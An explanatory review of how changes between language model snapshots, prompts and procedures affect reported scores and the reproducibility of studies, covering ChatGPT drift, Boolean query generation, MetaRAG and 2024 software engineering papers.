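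Each model got better on some tasks and worse on others. Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to show that large changes can happen, so the table is a poor guide to the size of a typical change. They note that *ChatLog*, a parallel project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5%.

Many answers also changed even when scores stayed steady. GPT-3.5's exam score moved by only 0.4 points between the snapshots, but 27.9% of its answers changed. On the opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice to check how much of this was random. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, so most of the 27% came from the change of snapshot.

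### Primes, composites and the choice of test set

The first version of the paper, released on July 18, 2023, used only primes in its test. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 84.0% to 51.1%, as shown in the table.

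The difference is a matter of arithmetic. If s is the share of primes in the test, p the accuracy on primes and c the accuracy on composites, then

accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × c

A model that always answers "composite" has p = 0 and c = 1. It scores 0% on the first test, where s = 1, and 50% on the revised one, where s = 0.5. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and 50%. The breakdown of answers that Chen and colleagues published gives p and c for each snapshot:

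| Snapshot | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Numbers called composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 36.9% |

In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" almost every time. With a different mix of primes and composites, its score could have risen instead of fallen. About 11% of the whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 are prime, so on a random sample, GPT-4's accuracies on primes and composites imply a score of about 73% for the March snapshot and 89% for the June one. Always answering "composite" would also score 89%, so the higher score would not show any skill at recognizing primes.

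### Capability and behaviour

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed the popular reading of the first version. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive initial training run, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through fine-tuning, a cheaper form of further training. A model may have a capability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence that capability had fallen.

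A test of behaviour measures the score function from the first section, f(W, P), for one prompt P, with everything except the weights W and the prompt held fixed. Capability is closer to the highest value of f(W, P) over all possible prompts. Each prompt researchers try gives only a lower bound on that value, so low scores from one or two prompts cannot show that the maximum has fallen.

To test their explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime and the June version almost always called them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing. Even when the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it often listed the possible factors and then stated that none divided the number, without doing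 the divisions.

The revised paper seems to contradict them because the March version of GPT-4 recognized 70.4% of its composites, but those composites were much easier. About 95% of the composites in the range have a factor below 30, and about 67% end in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, which rules out a prime. A rule that classified numbers ending in those digits as composite and all others as prime would score 100% on primes, about 67% on composites and about 84% overall. These scores are close to GPT-4's March scores of 97.6%, 70.4% and 84.0%.

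Because of this match, the revised test cannot distinguish a last-digit check from a real primality test, though the match does not prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit. Individual answers also fit the shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that the March version correctly handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 but wrote that 4323 was not divisible by 3. The balanced test fixed the problem of constant answers but did little to resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the reasoning.

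The happy-number task, which Narayanan and Kapoor's reply did not cover, is better evidence that the March version of GPT-4 was calculating. The most common correct answer, 1, was right for only about a third of the questions, so the March version could not have scored 83.6% by always giving the same answer. In June, about three quarters of GPT-4's answers were 1, and its score of 35.2% was close to what it would have scored by always answering 1. Its average reply had shrunk from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0, barely enough for a number in a box. The June version had stopped working through the problem in response to this prompt. The comparison does not show whether another prompt, perhaps one with worked examples, would have made it do so again.

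Many users already suspected that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took the paper as confirmation. OpenAI denied this, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the paper was not suggesting it. They also mention that a model may seem to get worse because people notice more of its limitations as they use it more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) likewise attributes the impression to rising standards among the people who judge the models.

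### Right answers in the wrong format

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. It counted a solution only if the returned text ran as it stood, and the June snapshots had begun to wrap their code in the marks that chat windows use to display a code block. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues also scored the programs after removing everything that was not code:

| Model | As returned, March | As returned, June | Code only, March | Code only, June |
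|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

The apparent collapse was entirely due to formatting. GPT-4 went from solving 26 of the 50 problems to solving 35. With so few problems, that rise could be chance, but there is no evidence here that its programming got worse. Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a fault, because the prompt asked for code only and a program that passes the reply directly to other software would break.

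"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" suggests that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and tests this with instructions unrelated to any particular skill. In one test, GPT-4 had to answer yes-or-no questions about 200 abstracts of scientific papers and put each answer in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" where the March version had written "[yes]". A scoring rule that ignored capitalization would have removed most or all of the drop.

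Other declines are harder to attribute to formatting. GPT-4 followed an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Its success rate on a combined instruction to remove quotation marks and add a comma after each word fell by 24 percentage points over the same period, although it followed each instruction alone about as well as before.

GPT-4's score with the Wikipedia agent rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, which is a counterexample to a general decline. The agent's software could read only replies in a set format, and in March GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but broke the format, which produced an error message. GPT-4 seems to have changed which formats it followed. GPT-3.5 did not consistently improve or decline.

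### The better prompt can change with the model

A comparison of prompting methods can still hold for a new model version if both methods' scores change by similar amounts. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do by asking the same mathematics questions with two prompts. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other told the model to think step by step first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

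| Task and model | March, direct | March, steps | March, gain | June, direct | June, steps | June, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-4 | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 27.0% | 83.6% | +56.6 | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 | 27.6% | 48.2% | +20.6 |

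The gains are in percentage points. The paper's text gives GPT-3.5's March gain on primes as +6.3 points, which contradicts the scores in its table.

A researcher who tested GPT-3.5 on the primes in the spring of 2023 would have concluded that step-by-step prompting made no difference. The score was 0.9 points lower with the prompt, well within the sampling error of about two points for a difference between two scores on 1,000 questions. Running the same script on the June snapshot, the researcher would have found a large benefit. A researcher using GPT-4 would have found a large benefit in March and none in June. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 34.4 points on the primes in March and trailed it by 25.1 in June.

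Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Its size here is the difference between the two gains:

interaction = (June steps − June direct) − (March steps − March direct)

Between March and June, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on accuracy in identifying primes rose by 16.7 points for GPT-3.5 and fell by 24.3 points for GPT-4, with a standard error of at most about three points. Because the change between versions depends on the prompt, no single correction for the model version could make the March and June scores agree.

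The replies suggest why the gains changed. In June, GPT-4's answers to the prime questions averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", even though the prompt asked for steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "[No]" before reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve that answer. In one example it answered "[No]", worked through some divisions and then concluded that the number was prime. In June it reasoned before answering. Part of GPT-3.5's gain may therefore depend on how answers are extracted, since scoring the March replies by their final statement would have marked that example correct.

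These prompts contained no solved examples, but the advantage of few-shot prompting can appear or disappear in the same way. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) asked the same two GPT-3.5 snapshots to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, at temperature zero. They compared a simple instruction with the same instruction followed by two solved examples, one toxic and one non-toxic.

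| Test set | Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 public comments | Instruction only | 76.7% | 67.1% |
| 1,000 public comments | With two examples | 73.3% | 77.4% |
| 174 GitHub discussions | Instruction only | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| 174 GitHub discussions | With two examples | 81.6% | 77.6% |

On the public comments, the examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in March and raised it by 10.3 in June. The March difference could be chance, but the June difference is about five standard errors from zero. On the GitHub discussions, the examples raised accuracy negligibly in March and lowered it by 4.6 points in June. The June drop amounts to only eight discussions and could also be chance.

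The accuracy figures for the public comments need the same caution as those for the primes, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would score 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt that Ma and colleagues tried. The scores mostly measure how often a model wrongly called a harmless comment toxic. Some comparisons had the same result with both snapshots. For example, a more detailed instruction without examples beat both of these prompts on the public comments, scoring 91.5% in March and 92.8% in June.

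Many models from 2026 add a complication by reasoning in writing even when the prompt asks for only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from doing this in the "direct" condition. They compared answers that the prompt merely requested with forced answers, for which they wrote the start of the reply and stopped the model a few words later.

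Switching from requested to forced direct answers changed which model gained more from step-by-step prompting in about one in five pairs of models. With its built-in reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics by one measure and 16.0 by the other. The choice also reversed the average effect of few-shot prompting on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. Five examples with answers but no reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the team requested a direct answer and raised it by 2.87 points when they forced one.

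Ariel and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the examples, which made the models reason less. When asked for only the answer and given no examples, the models still gave long answers to 43.7% of the questions. With examples, which contained no reasoning to imitate, this fell to 4.0%. The measured value of few-shot prompting thus depends on how much a model reasons when the prompt asks for only the answer.

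### An announced change

OpenAI gave the March and June snapshots different identifiers, and it announced the June snapshots two weeks before it was due to move the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to them. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show how responses change for someone who calls an alias before and after such a move. They do not show that OpenAI silently changed a snapshot, which would require repeated tests of one fixed identifier. Researchers could still use the March version of GPT-4 in July by specifying gpt-4-0314.

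Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish between a model that changes under the same version name and an alias that moves to a new version. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, cites Chen and colleagues for changes "not accompanied by version-string changes". Ma and colleagues call the alias updates silent, but explain that by this they mean the same request reaches a different model.

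Two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI added a note to its June announcement. The company acknowledged that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" in a new version and said this was why it let customers choose a dated snapshot. It also postponed the retirement of the March snapshots from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest. Researchers can rerun an experiment on the same snapshot only while the provider keeps it available.

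An undated model name is also ambiguous in reviews that combine many studies. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticizes a meta-analysis of language models in mental health care on this ground. The meta-analysis's search covered November 2022 to March 2026, when "GPT-4" could mean any of several snapshots. Averaging results from different snapshots as if they came from one model would hide differences as large as the drop in accuracy on the prime-number test.

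### Later comparisons of dated versions

Other researchers have repeated the design with different tasks, and the direction of change has varied. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), GPT-4's accuracy rose from 59.9% with the March 2023 snapshot to 70.1% in June and 71.7% in November, while both later GPT-3.5 snapshots were less accurate than the March one. Chen and colleagues had tested the same four March and June snapshots on prime numbers and found the opposite trend for each model.

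A small change in accuracy can hide a large change in the kinds of errors a model makes. *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared how well the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found comments that moderators should remove. Accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.8%, but the share of rule-breaking comments that the model caught fell from 55.7% to 44.7%. When the August snapshot did flag a comment, it was right more often than the May snapshot.

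Benchmark scores can also shift substantially between versions of open-weight models. *The Moving Target* (2026) measured 40 score changes between successive generations of open-weight chat models. The average absolute change was 8.0 percentage points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. Researchers who need a score from an older version can still load its weights.

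## Two attempts to repeat GPT-3.5 studies of search

Chen and colleagues wrote their own prompts and ran both snapshots while OpenAI still offered them. Researchers who repeat someone else's study rarely have either advantage, and this caused problems for two reproductions in information retrieval, the study of search systems. One repeated a study of ChatGPT that had published its prompts but not its full procedure. The other repeated a question-answering study that had released neither prompts nor code for the systems it compared.

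### Search queries for medical reviews

The authors of a systematic review try to find every published study on a narrow medical question. They search with a Boolean query, which combines terms with AND, OR and NOT, as in this invented example:

```
("vitamin D" OR cholecalciferol) AND (falls OR fracture) AND (elderly OR aged)
```

In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write Boolean queries from the titles of systematic reviews. They ran the queries on PubMed, a database of medical literature, and measured precision (the share of retrieved records that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant records that the query retrieves). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall matters most to reviewers because they need to avoid missing evidence. On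 72 reviews from CLEF TAR, a public test collection, queries written by experts had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of only 0.02.

The team printed its prompts in full. Three (q1 to q3) contained only instructions, while q4 and q5 added one solved example, a review title with its expert query. A longer "guided" prompt led the model through four steps, starting from a seed study, a paper already known to be relevant. The team tested this prompt on the Seed collection, which has 40 topics that come with such papers.

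The model was harder to identify. The experiments used ChatGPT's web interface in early January 2023, before OpenAI offered the model through its API. The paper calls the model the "January 9 version" and acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed it without disclosure during the two weeks of testing. OpenAI updated the model on January 30 with a one-sentence release note, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023).

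In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) inferred from the dates that the model had been a version of GPT-3.5. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5-1106, GPT-3.5-0125, GPT-4-1106 and two models from Mistral AI's API. They also ran two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Zephyr, on their own machines. To measure random variation, they repeated each prompt with fixed random seeds, using ten seeds for GPT-3.5-1106 and the Mistral API models and five for GPT-3.5-0125 and GPT-4.

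Staudinger and colleagues report far higher precision on CLEF TAR than the original study, with maximums of 0.345 for GPT-3.5-1106 and 0.378 for GPT-4, against 0.096. These three figures come from different prompts. With prompt q1, GPT-3.5-1106 reached 0.345, against 0.054 in the original study, and with q3, GPT-4 reached 0.378, against 0.084. The original study's best precision with any prompt was 0.117.

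The queries found fewer of the relevant studies, so their higher precision did not make them better for reviewers. With q4, the original study's best prompt for recall, GPT-3.5-1106 had a recall of 0.139, compared with 0.504 for ChatGPT.

For six of the eight query types, no model matched the original precision on the Seed collection. Of the other two, one had no published score and one scored higher than the original. The guided prompt failed most clearly. Its recall fell from 0.517 to 0.035 with GPT-3.5-1106, which produced no query in 181 of about 400 attempts.

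### The claim of beating the baselines

The original study claimed that on CLEF TAR, ChatGPT's queries had higher F1 scores than queries from experts and from two older automated methods. It made no such claim for the Seed collection, where ChatGPT did worse. Staudinger and colleagues confirm both findings, but their figures support the CLEF TAR claim only for some models. The experts' queries had an F1 of 0.029. GPT-3.5-1106 scored between 0.084 and 0.134, depending on the prompt, while GPT-3.5-0125 scored between 0.021 and 0.027. A team testing only the later snapshot would have concluded that the model beat the automated methods but not the experts.

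Staudinger and colleagues also copied the baseline scores for their comparison from the original paper, because they could not work out how the original team had converted the experts' queries, which CLEF TAR does not store in a form that PubMed accepts.

### A reply from the original team

The four original researchers answered with a reproduction of their own. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, argue that the 2024 team had departed from their procedure in three ways that could affect the scores:

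- The original team had discarded malformed queries and generated new ones. The 2024 team scored whatever the model produced, although 1,771 of 11,200 queries had misplaced parentheses.
- The original team had used the best seed study for each guided prompt, and the 2024 team used a random one.
- The 2024 team moved part of each prompt for the GPT models into a system prompt and required the answer in JSON, a structured data format.

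The original paper mentions regenerating malformed queries, but not how often this happened or how the team extracted queries from the surrounding text. In the new runs, software checked each query's syntax and whether it retrieved between one and a million records. If a query failed either check, the software prompted the model again, up to 20 times. The table compares the three sets of results on CLEF TAR. Both reproductions used GPT-3.5-1106.

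| Prompt | Precision, 2023 | Precision, 2024 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2023 | Recall, 2024 | Recall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0.054 | 0.345 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.342 |
| q2 | 0.117 | 0.319 | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.364 |
| q3 | 0.084 | 0.320 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.115 | 0.436 |
| q4 (one example) | 0.075 | 0.284 | 0.106 | 0.504 | 0.139 | 0.511 |
| q5 (one example) | 0.096 | 0.290 | 0.093 | 0.334 | 0.150 | 0.414 |

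The 2025 scores are fairly close to the original ones for q4 and q5, but recall for q1 to q3 is about three times as high as in 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be better, or that its training data may have included the test reviews, which are public. Their stricter check may also have helped. It replaced every query that found nothing, whereas the original paper describes replacing only incorrectly formatted queries.

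The reply attributes the 2024 team's low scores mainly to validation. This is plausible for recall, since a broken query finds nothing, but the researchers don't report running their own procedure without validation. Validation also doesn't easily explain why precision was higher in 2024, because queries that retrieve nothing should lower average precision unless the average excludes them.

The evidence on output format is mixed. In an example from Staudinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5-1106 wrote a plain-text query that retrieved 78 records, including 35% of the relevant studies. When the model had to answer in JSON, its query retrieved three records, none of them relevant. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between formats across the CLEF TAR topics, but they tested only q4, a prompt that shows the model what a good query looks like. Format may matter more for q1, the prompt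 used in the thyroid-cancer example and for the result with a precision of 0.345.

For the guided prompt, the reply reports a recall of 0.644 with the best seed study. Nobody can identify the best seed study until the queries have been scored, so this figure and the original 0.517 are closer to a maximum than to the recall a librarian could expect. The original paper described the seed study only as "well-chosen", and a second team could reasonably have missed what that meant.

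### A question-answering system that checks itself

In the other case, the missing information included prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, introduced MetaRAG, a system for questions that require facts from several documents. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection, here Wikipedia, and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. MetaRAG adds a loop of three steps:

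1. Monitoring: a smaller model answers the same question. If the similarity between the two answers is below a threshold, normally 0.4, the system moves on to evaluation. Otherwise it returns GPT-3.5's answer.
2. Evaluation: GPT-3.5 judges whether it could answer from memory, and another model judges whether the passages contain enough information. GPT-3.5 also checks its answer for common errors, such as incomplete reasoning.
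3. Planning: depending on the diagnosis, the system searches again, tells GPT-3.5 to rely only on its memory or only on the passages, or has it recheck its reasoning. It then produces a new answer, for up to five rounds.

The MetaRAG paper lists the model as gpt-35-turbo-16k at temperature zero, with no snapshot date. It prints short versions of some prompts and links to code for MetaRAG, but the team released no code or prompts for the eight methods it used as baselines. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026) repeated the experiments in *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and wrote the baselines themselves from the papers that introduced each method. They also used an undated model name, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, and note that OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since the original study. They emailed the original team three times but got no answer.

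The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, on 500 questions from each of two datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, reproduced | 2WikiMultiHopQA, original | 2WikiMultiHopQA, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting, no search | 20.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 25.6 |
| Chain of thought, no search | 22.4 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| Standard RAG, one search | 24.6 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
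| ReAct (alternates reasoning and actions) | 24.8 | 31.8 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Self-Ask (splits up the question) | 28.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| FLARE (searches when unsure) | 29.2 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| IRCoT (searches between reasoning steps) | 31.4 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| Reflexion (criticizes its own answers) | 30.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

MetaRAG still has the highest exact-match score on both datasets, but its lead over the best baseline shrank from 6.4 points to 0.6 on HotpotQA and from 11.0 to 2.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 0.6-point lead is three questions out of 500. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková mark it as statistically significant, which is doubtful. Even if MetaRAG had beaten FLARE on three questions and tied on the other 497, a paired t-test would give p ≈ 0.08.

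They also write that MetaRAG "consistently outperforms" the baselines, but this does not hold for F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, MetaRAG's F1 fell from 50.8 to 38.9, below FLARE (40.4) and IRCoT (39.9).

The reproduction did not confirm two secondary conclusions. Zhou and colleagues found that systems that criticize their own answers did better than those that do not, but in the reproduction Reflexion only tied with standard RAG on HotpotQA. They also found that MetaRAG's relative gain over Reflexion was larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA (34.6%) than on HotpotQA (26.0%). In the reproduction, the gain was smaller on 2WikiMultiHopQA (about 7%) than on HotpotQA (about 11%).

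### Possible causes of the lower scores

The two teams used different questions because the original team had not published its sample, so the textbook formula applies. It gives a standard error of about three points for the difference between the two MetaRAG scores on each dataset. Chance could explain the drop of 3.6 points on HotpotQA but probably not the drop of 9.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

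Differences in retrieval may also explain the different scores. The original paper doesn't explain how it combined two search methods, and its code refers to a reranker (a model that reorders search results) that the paper never mentions. When Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková added a reranker called BGE, MetaRAG's exact-match score rose to 38.8 on HotpotQA, above the original paper's score, and to 36.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Another reranker, RankGPT, raised the HotpotQA score further, to 40.1, while the other four helped less than BGE or lowered the scores. But retrieval cannot explain why standard prompting, which involves no search, gained 6.4 points on HotpotQA.

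The monitoring step also triggered evaluation more often in the reproduction. With a threshold of 0.2, Zhou and colleagues sent about 15% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions on to evaluation. Over at most five rounds, that is at most 0.75 evaluations per question on average, whereas the reproduction had 1.5. GPT-3.5's answers may have changed so that they looked less similar to the smaller model's, but a different prompt or a different smaller model could have had the same effect.

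The best threshold also changed, from 0.4 in the original study to 0.2 in the reproduction. Lowering it in the reproduction raised MetaRAG's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 33.4 to 38.1, so about half of the 9.4-point drop may come from keeping a setting that no longer suited the rest of the system. The higher score is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same 500 questions they used to measure the result.

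### Why one gap cannot be divided

Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková list changes to GPT-3.5 and missing prompts among the reasons for their different scores, but they cannot tell how much each contributed. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a paper reports a score of 70%. A second team has to write its own prompt, uses a newer model and gets 60%. If someone could test every combination, the results might be:

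| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 70 (published) | 74 |
| New prompt | 62 | 60 (second team) |

The 10-point drop is the sum of three parts:

prompt effect, on the old model = 62 − 70 = −8

model effect, with the old prompt = 74 − 70 = +4

interaction = (60 − 62) − (74 − 70) = −6

total = −8 + 4 − 6 = −10

In this example, the new model is better with the old prompt and slightly worse with the new one. But the second team knows only the scores of 70 and 60. If the unknown scores were 60 for the old prompt on the new model and 71 for the new prompt on the old model, the prompt effect would be +1, the model effect −10 and the interaction −1, which still add up to −10. The team has one equation with three unknowns, and repeating its own experiment would only make the 60 more precise.

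What the team can learn depends on what is still available:

| Old prompt | Old model | Cells the team can fill | What it learns, with the numbers in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Available | Both missing cells | All three parts |
| Published | Gone | Old prompt, new model (74) | Model effect of +4. The other −14 combines prompt effect and interaction |
| Lost | Available | New prompt, old model (62) | Prompt effect of −8. The other −2 combines model effect and interaction |
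| Lost | Gone | Neither | Only the total of −10 |

Once the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can test the new prompt on it or rerun the old prompt to see how much the published result of 70 varied by chance. If the original authors later find their prompt, the team can still test it on the new model.

Changing the prompt lowers the score by 8 points on the old model and 14 on the new one, so even with all four cells, researchers can't give a single figure for how much of the drop the prompt caused. They have to report the interaction separately or say which model they mean.

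The Boolean query studies provide a real table with all four cells, because both teams ran both of the later GPT-3.5 snapshots. These are the precision scores for q1 on CLEF TAR, with the teams' procedures in place of the prompts:

| Procedure | GPT-3.5-1106 | GPT-3.5-0125 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no validation | 0.345 | 0.064 | −0.281 |
| 2025, with validation | 0.147 | 0.145 | −0.002 |

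The interaction is −0.002 − (−0.281) = 0.279, almost as large as the biggest difference in the table. With the 2025 procedure, OpenAI's update made almost no difference to precision, but a reader who saw only the 2024 results would conclude that it had ruined the model for this task. ChatGPT's January 2023 version cannot be added to the table, so the part of the gap that comes from replacing it is unknown.

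The problem is larger for MetaRAG because at least four things changed or may have changed: the prompts, the model version, the sample of questions and the retrieval method. With two options for each, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the two papers report scores for two of them. Eight of the 16 require the original version of GPT-3.5, which the original paper does not identify by date.

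## Re-running software engineering studies from 2024

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat every suitable study they found in conference proceedings, whereas the teams that repeated the Boolean-query and MetaRAG papers each chose one study. Their main source was the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), where 78 of about 425 papers reported experiments with language models. Few of these came with usable code, so Angermeir's team added seven papers from the 2024 conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), considering only those with an ACM artifact badge.

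| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Code and data looked complete | 18 |
| Code ran, sometimes after repairs | 5 |
| Results partly reproduced | 2 |
| Results fully reproduced | 0 |

Angermeir and colleagues describe the 64 OpenAI papers that dropped out as non-reproducible, but nobody tested whether their scores were right. Other researchers could still write their own code from a paper's description, which ACM would call a replication. The team did not try this. They also did not ask the original authors for missing files, because they thought such help might bias the results. The original authors might have been able to supply what was missing for some of the 64 papers.

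### Thirty runs and an interval

The team put each working study in a container, a self-contained copy of its software environment, and ran it 30 times or until the cost reached $500. Only one study, on translating code, reached the limit, and the team stopped it after 15 runs at about $30 each. The other four cost between $30 and $40 each for all 30 runs.

To compare an original score with the new ones, the team used a Bayesian bootstrap, which estimates the spread of some data without assuming a normal distribution. For n runs with scores x₁, …, xₙ, it works as follows:

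1. Draw n random positive weights that add up to 1, and attach one to each score.
2. Sort the scores and add up their weights from the lowest score upwards. The score at which the total reaches 0.025 is the 2.5th percentile, and the score at which it reaches 0.975 is the 97.5th.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new weights and average each percentile.

The two averages form the 95% interval for a single run against which the team checked each original score.

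The interval is slightly too narrow for this purpose because it cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest scores observed. If the original score came from the same process as the n new scores, and no scores were tied, it would fall outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1). That probability is 6.5% for 30 runs and 12.5% for 15, so an interval meant to miss 5% of genuine repeats will miss more than 5% of them.

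A full reproduction is also hard to achieve when a paper reports many scores. One of the five studies had 32. If each score had an independent 95% chance of falling inside its interval, all 32 would do so with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so even a perfect repeat would usually fail. The number and size of the misses are therefore more informative than the finding that no study was fully reproduced.

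### Three studies with different scores

| Study | Model named in the paper | Snapshot in the new runs | Runs | Original scores inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Summarizing code | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | None |
| Writing regular expressions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | 5 of 26 |
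| Detecting vulnerabilities | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | About two-thirds |
| Parsing logs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 0125 | The same | 30 | 25 of 32 |

The largest gap was in code translation. In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) had seven models translate programs between five languages. They counted a translation as correct if it compiled, ran and passed the program's tests. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiments on 200 Python programs and 200 Go programs, each translated into the four other languages. For Python, the original success rate was 79.9% and the new interval was 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go, the original rate was 85.5% and the new interval was 50.1% to 54.5%.

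With 800 translations per source language, a gap of about 30 points means that about 240 more translations failed. A different snapshot could be responsible, but the team also had to build the software environment for all five languages itself, using the compiler versions listed in the paper. If part of that environment differed, correct translations could have failed. Pan and colleagues broke down their own results into compilation errors and failed tests. The same breakdown for the new runs would help to separate these explanations, but the paper on those runs gives only success rates.

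The code summarization study is the clearest test of few-shot prompting among the five. In *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)*, Ahmed, Pai and colleagues (2023) asked models to write a short comment describing a function. Their baseline prompt contained three solved examples, which the BM25 search algorithm chose for their similarity to the function. Their own method, ASAP, extended this prompt with the function's repository and file path, the roles of its variables and other names, and how data flows between them. The scores below use BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a comment shares with the one a developer wrote.

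| Language | Baseline, original | ASAP, original | ASAP, new interval | ASAP against baseline in the new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 16.68 | 16.96 | 19.0 to 19.6 | Slightly ahead |
| Python | 15.01 | 16.38 | 14.5 to 15.5 | Behind |
| PHP | 18.48 | 19.99 | 16.6 to 17.0 | Behind |

In Python and PHP, the proposed method now does worse than the baseline it was meant to improve. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer snapshot needs a different prompt. This would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that the better GPT-3.5 prompt also changed with the snapshot. But the released code had no instructions for running ASAP, so Angermeir's team assumed that it should switch on all three additions. If that assumption was wrong, it could also have changed the comparison.

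The reversal is evidence against ASAP with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model for which the original evidence was weakest. The original study had found gains of 2% to 9% with that model, and the gain for Java was not statistically significant (p = 0.95). With two older models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the gains on the same three languages ranged from 8% to 19%. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that ASAP worked better with models that continue plain text than with chat models. OpenAI had withdrawn both older models, so nobody could re-test the larger gains.

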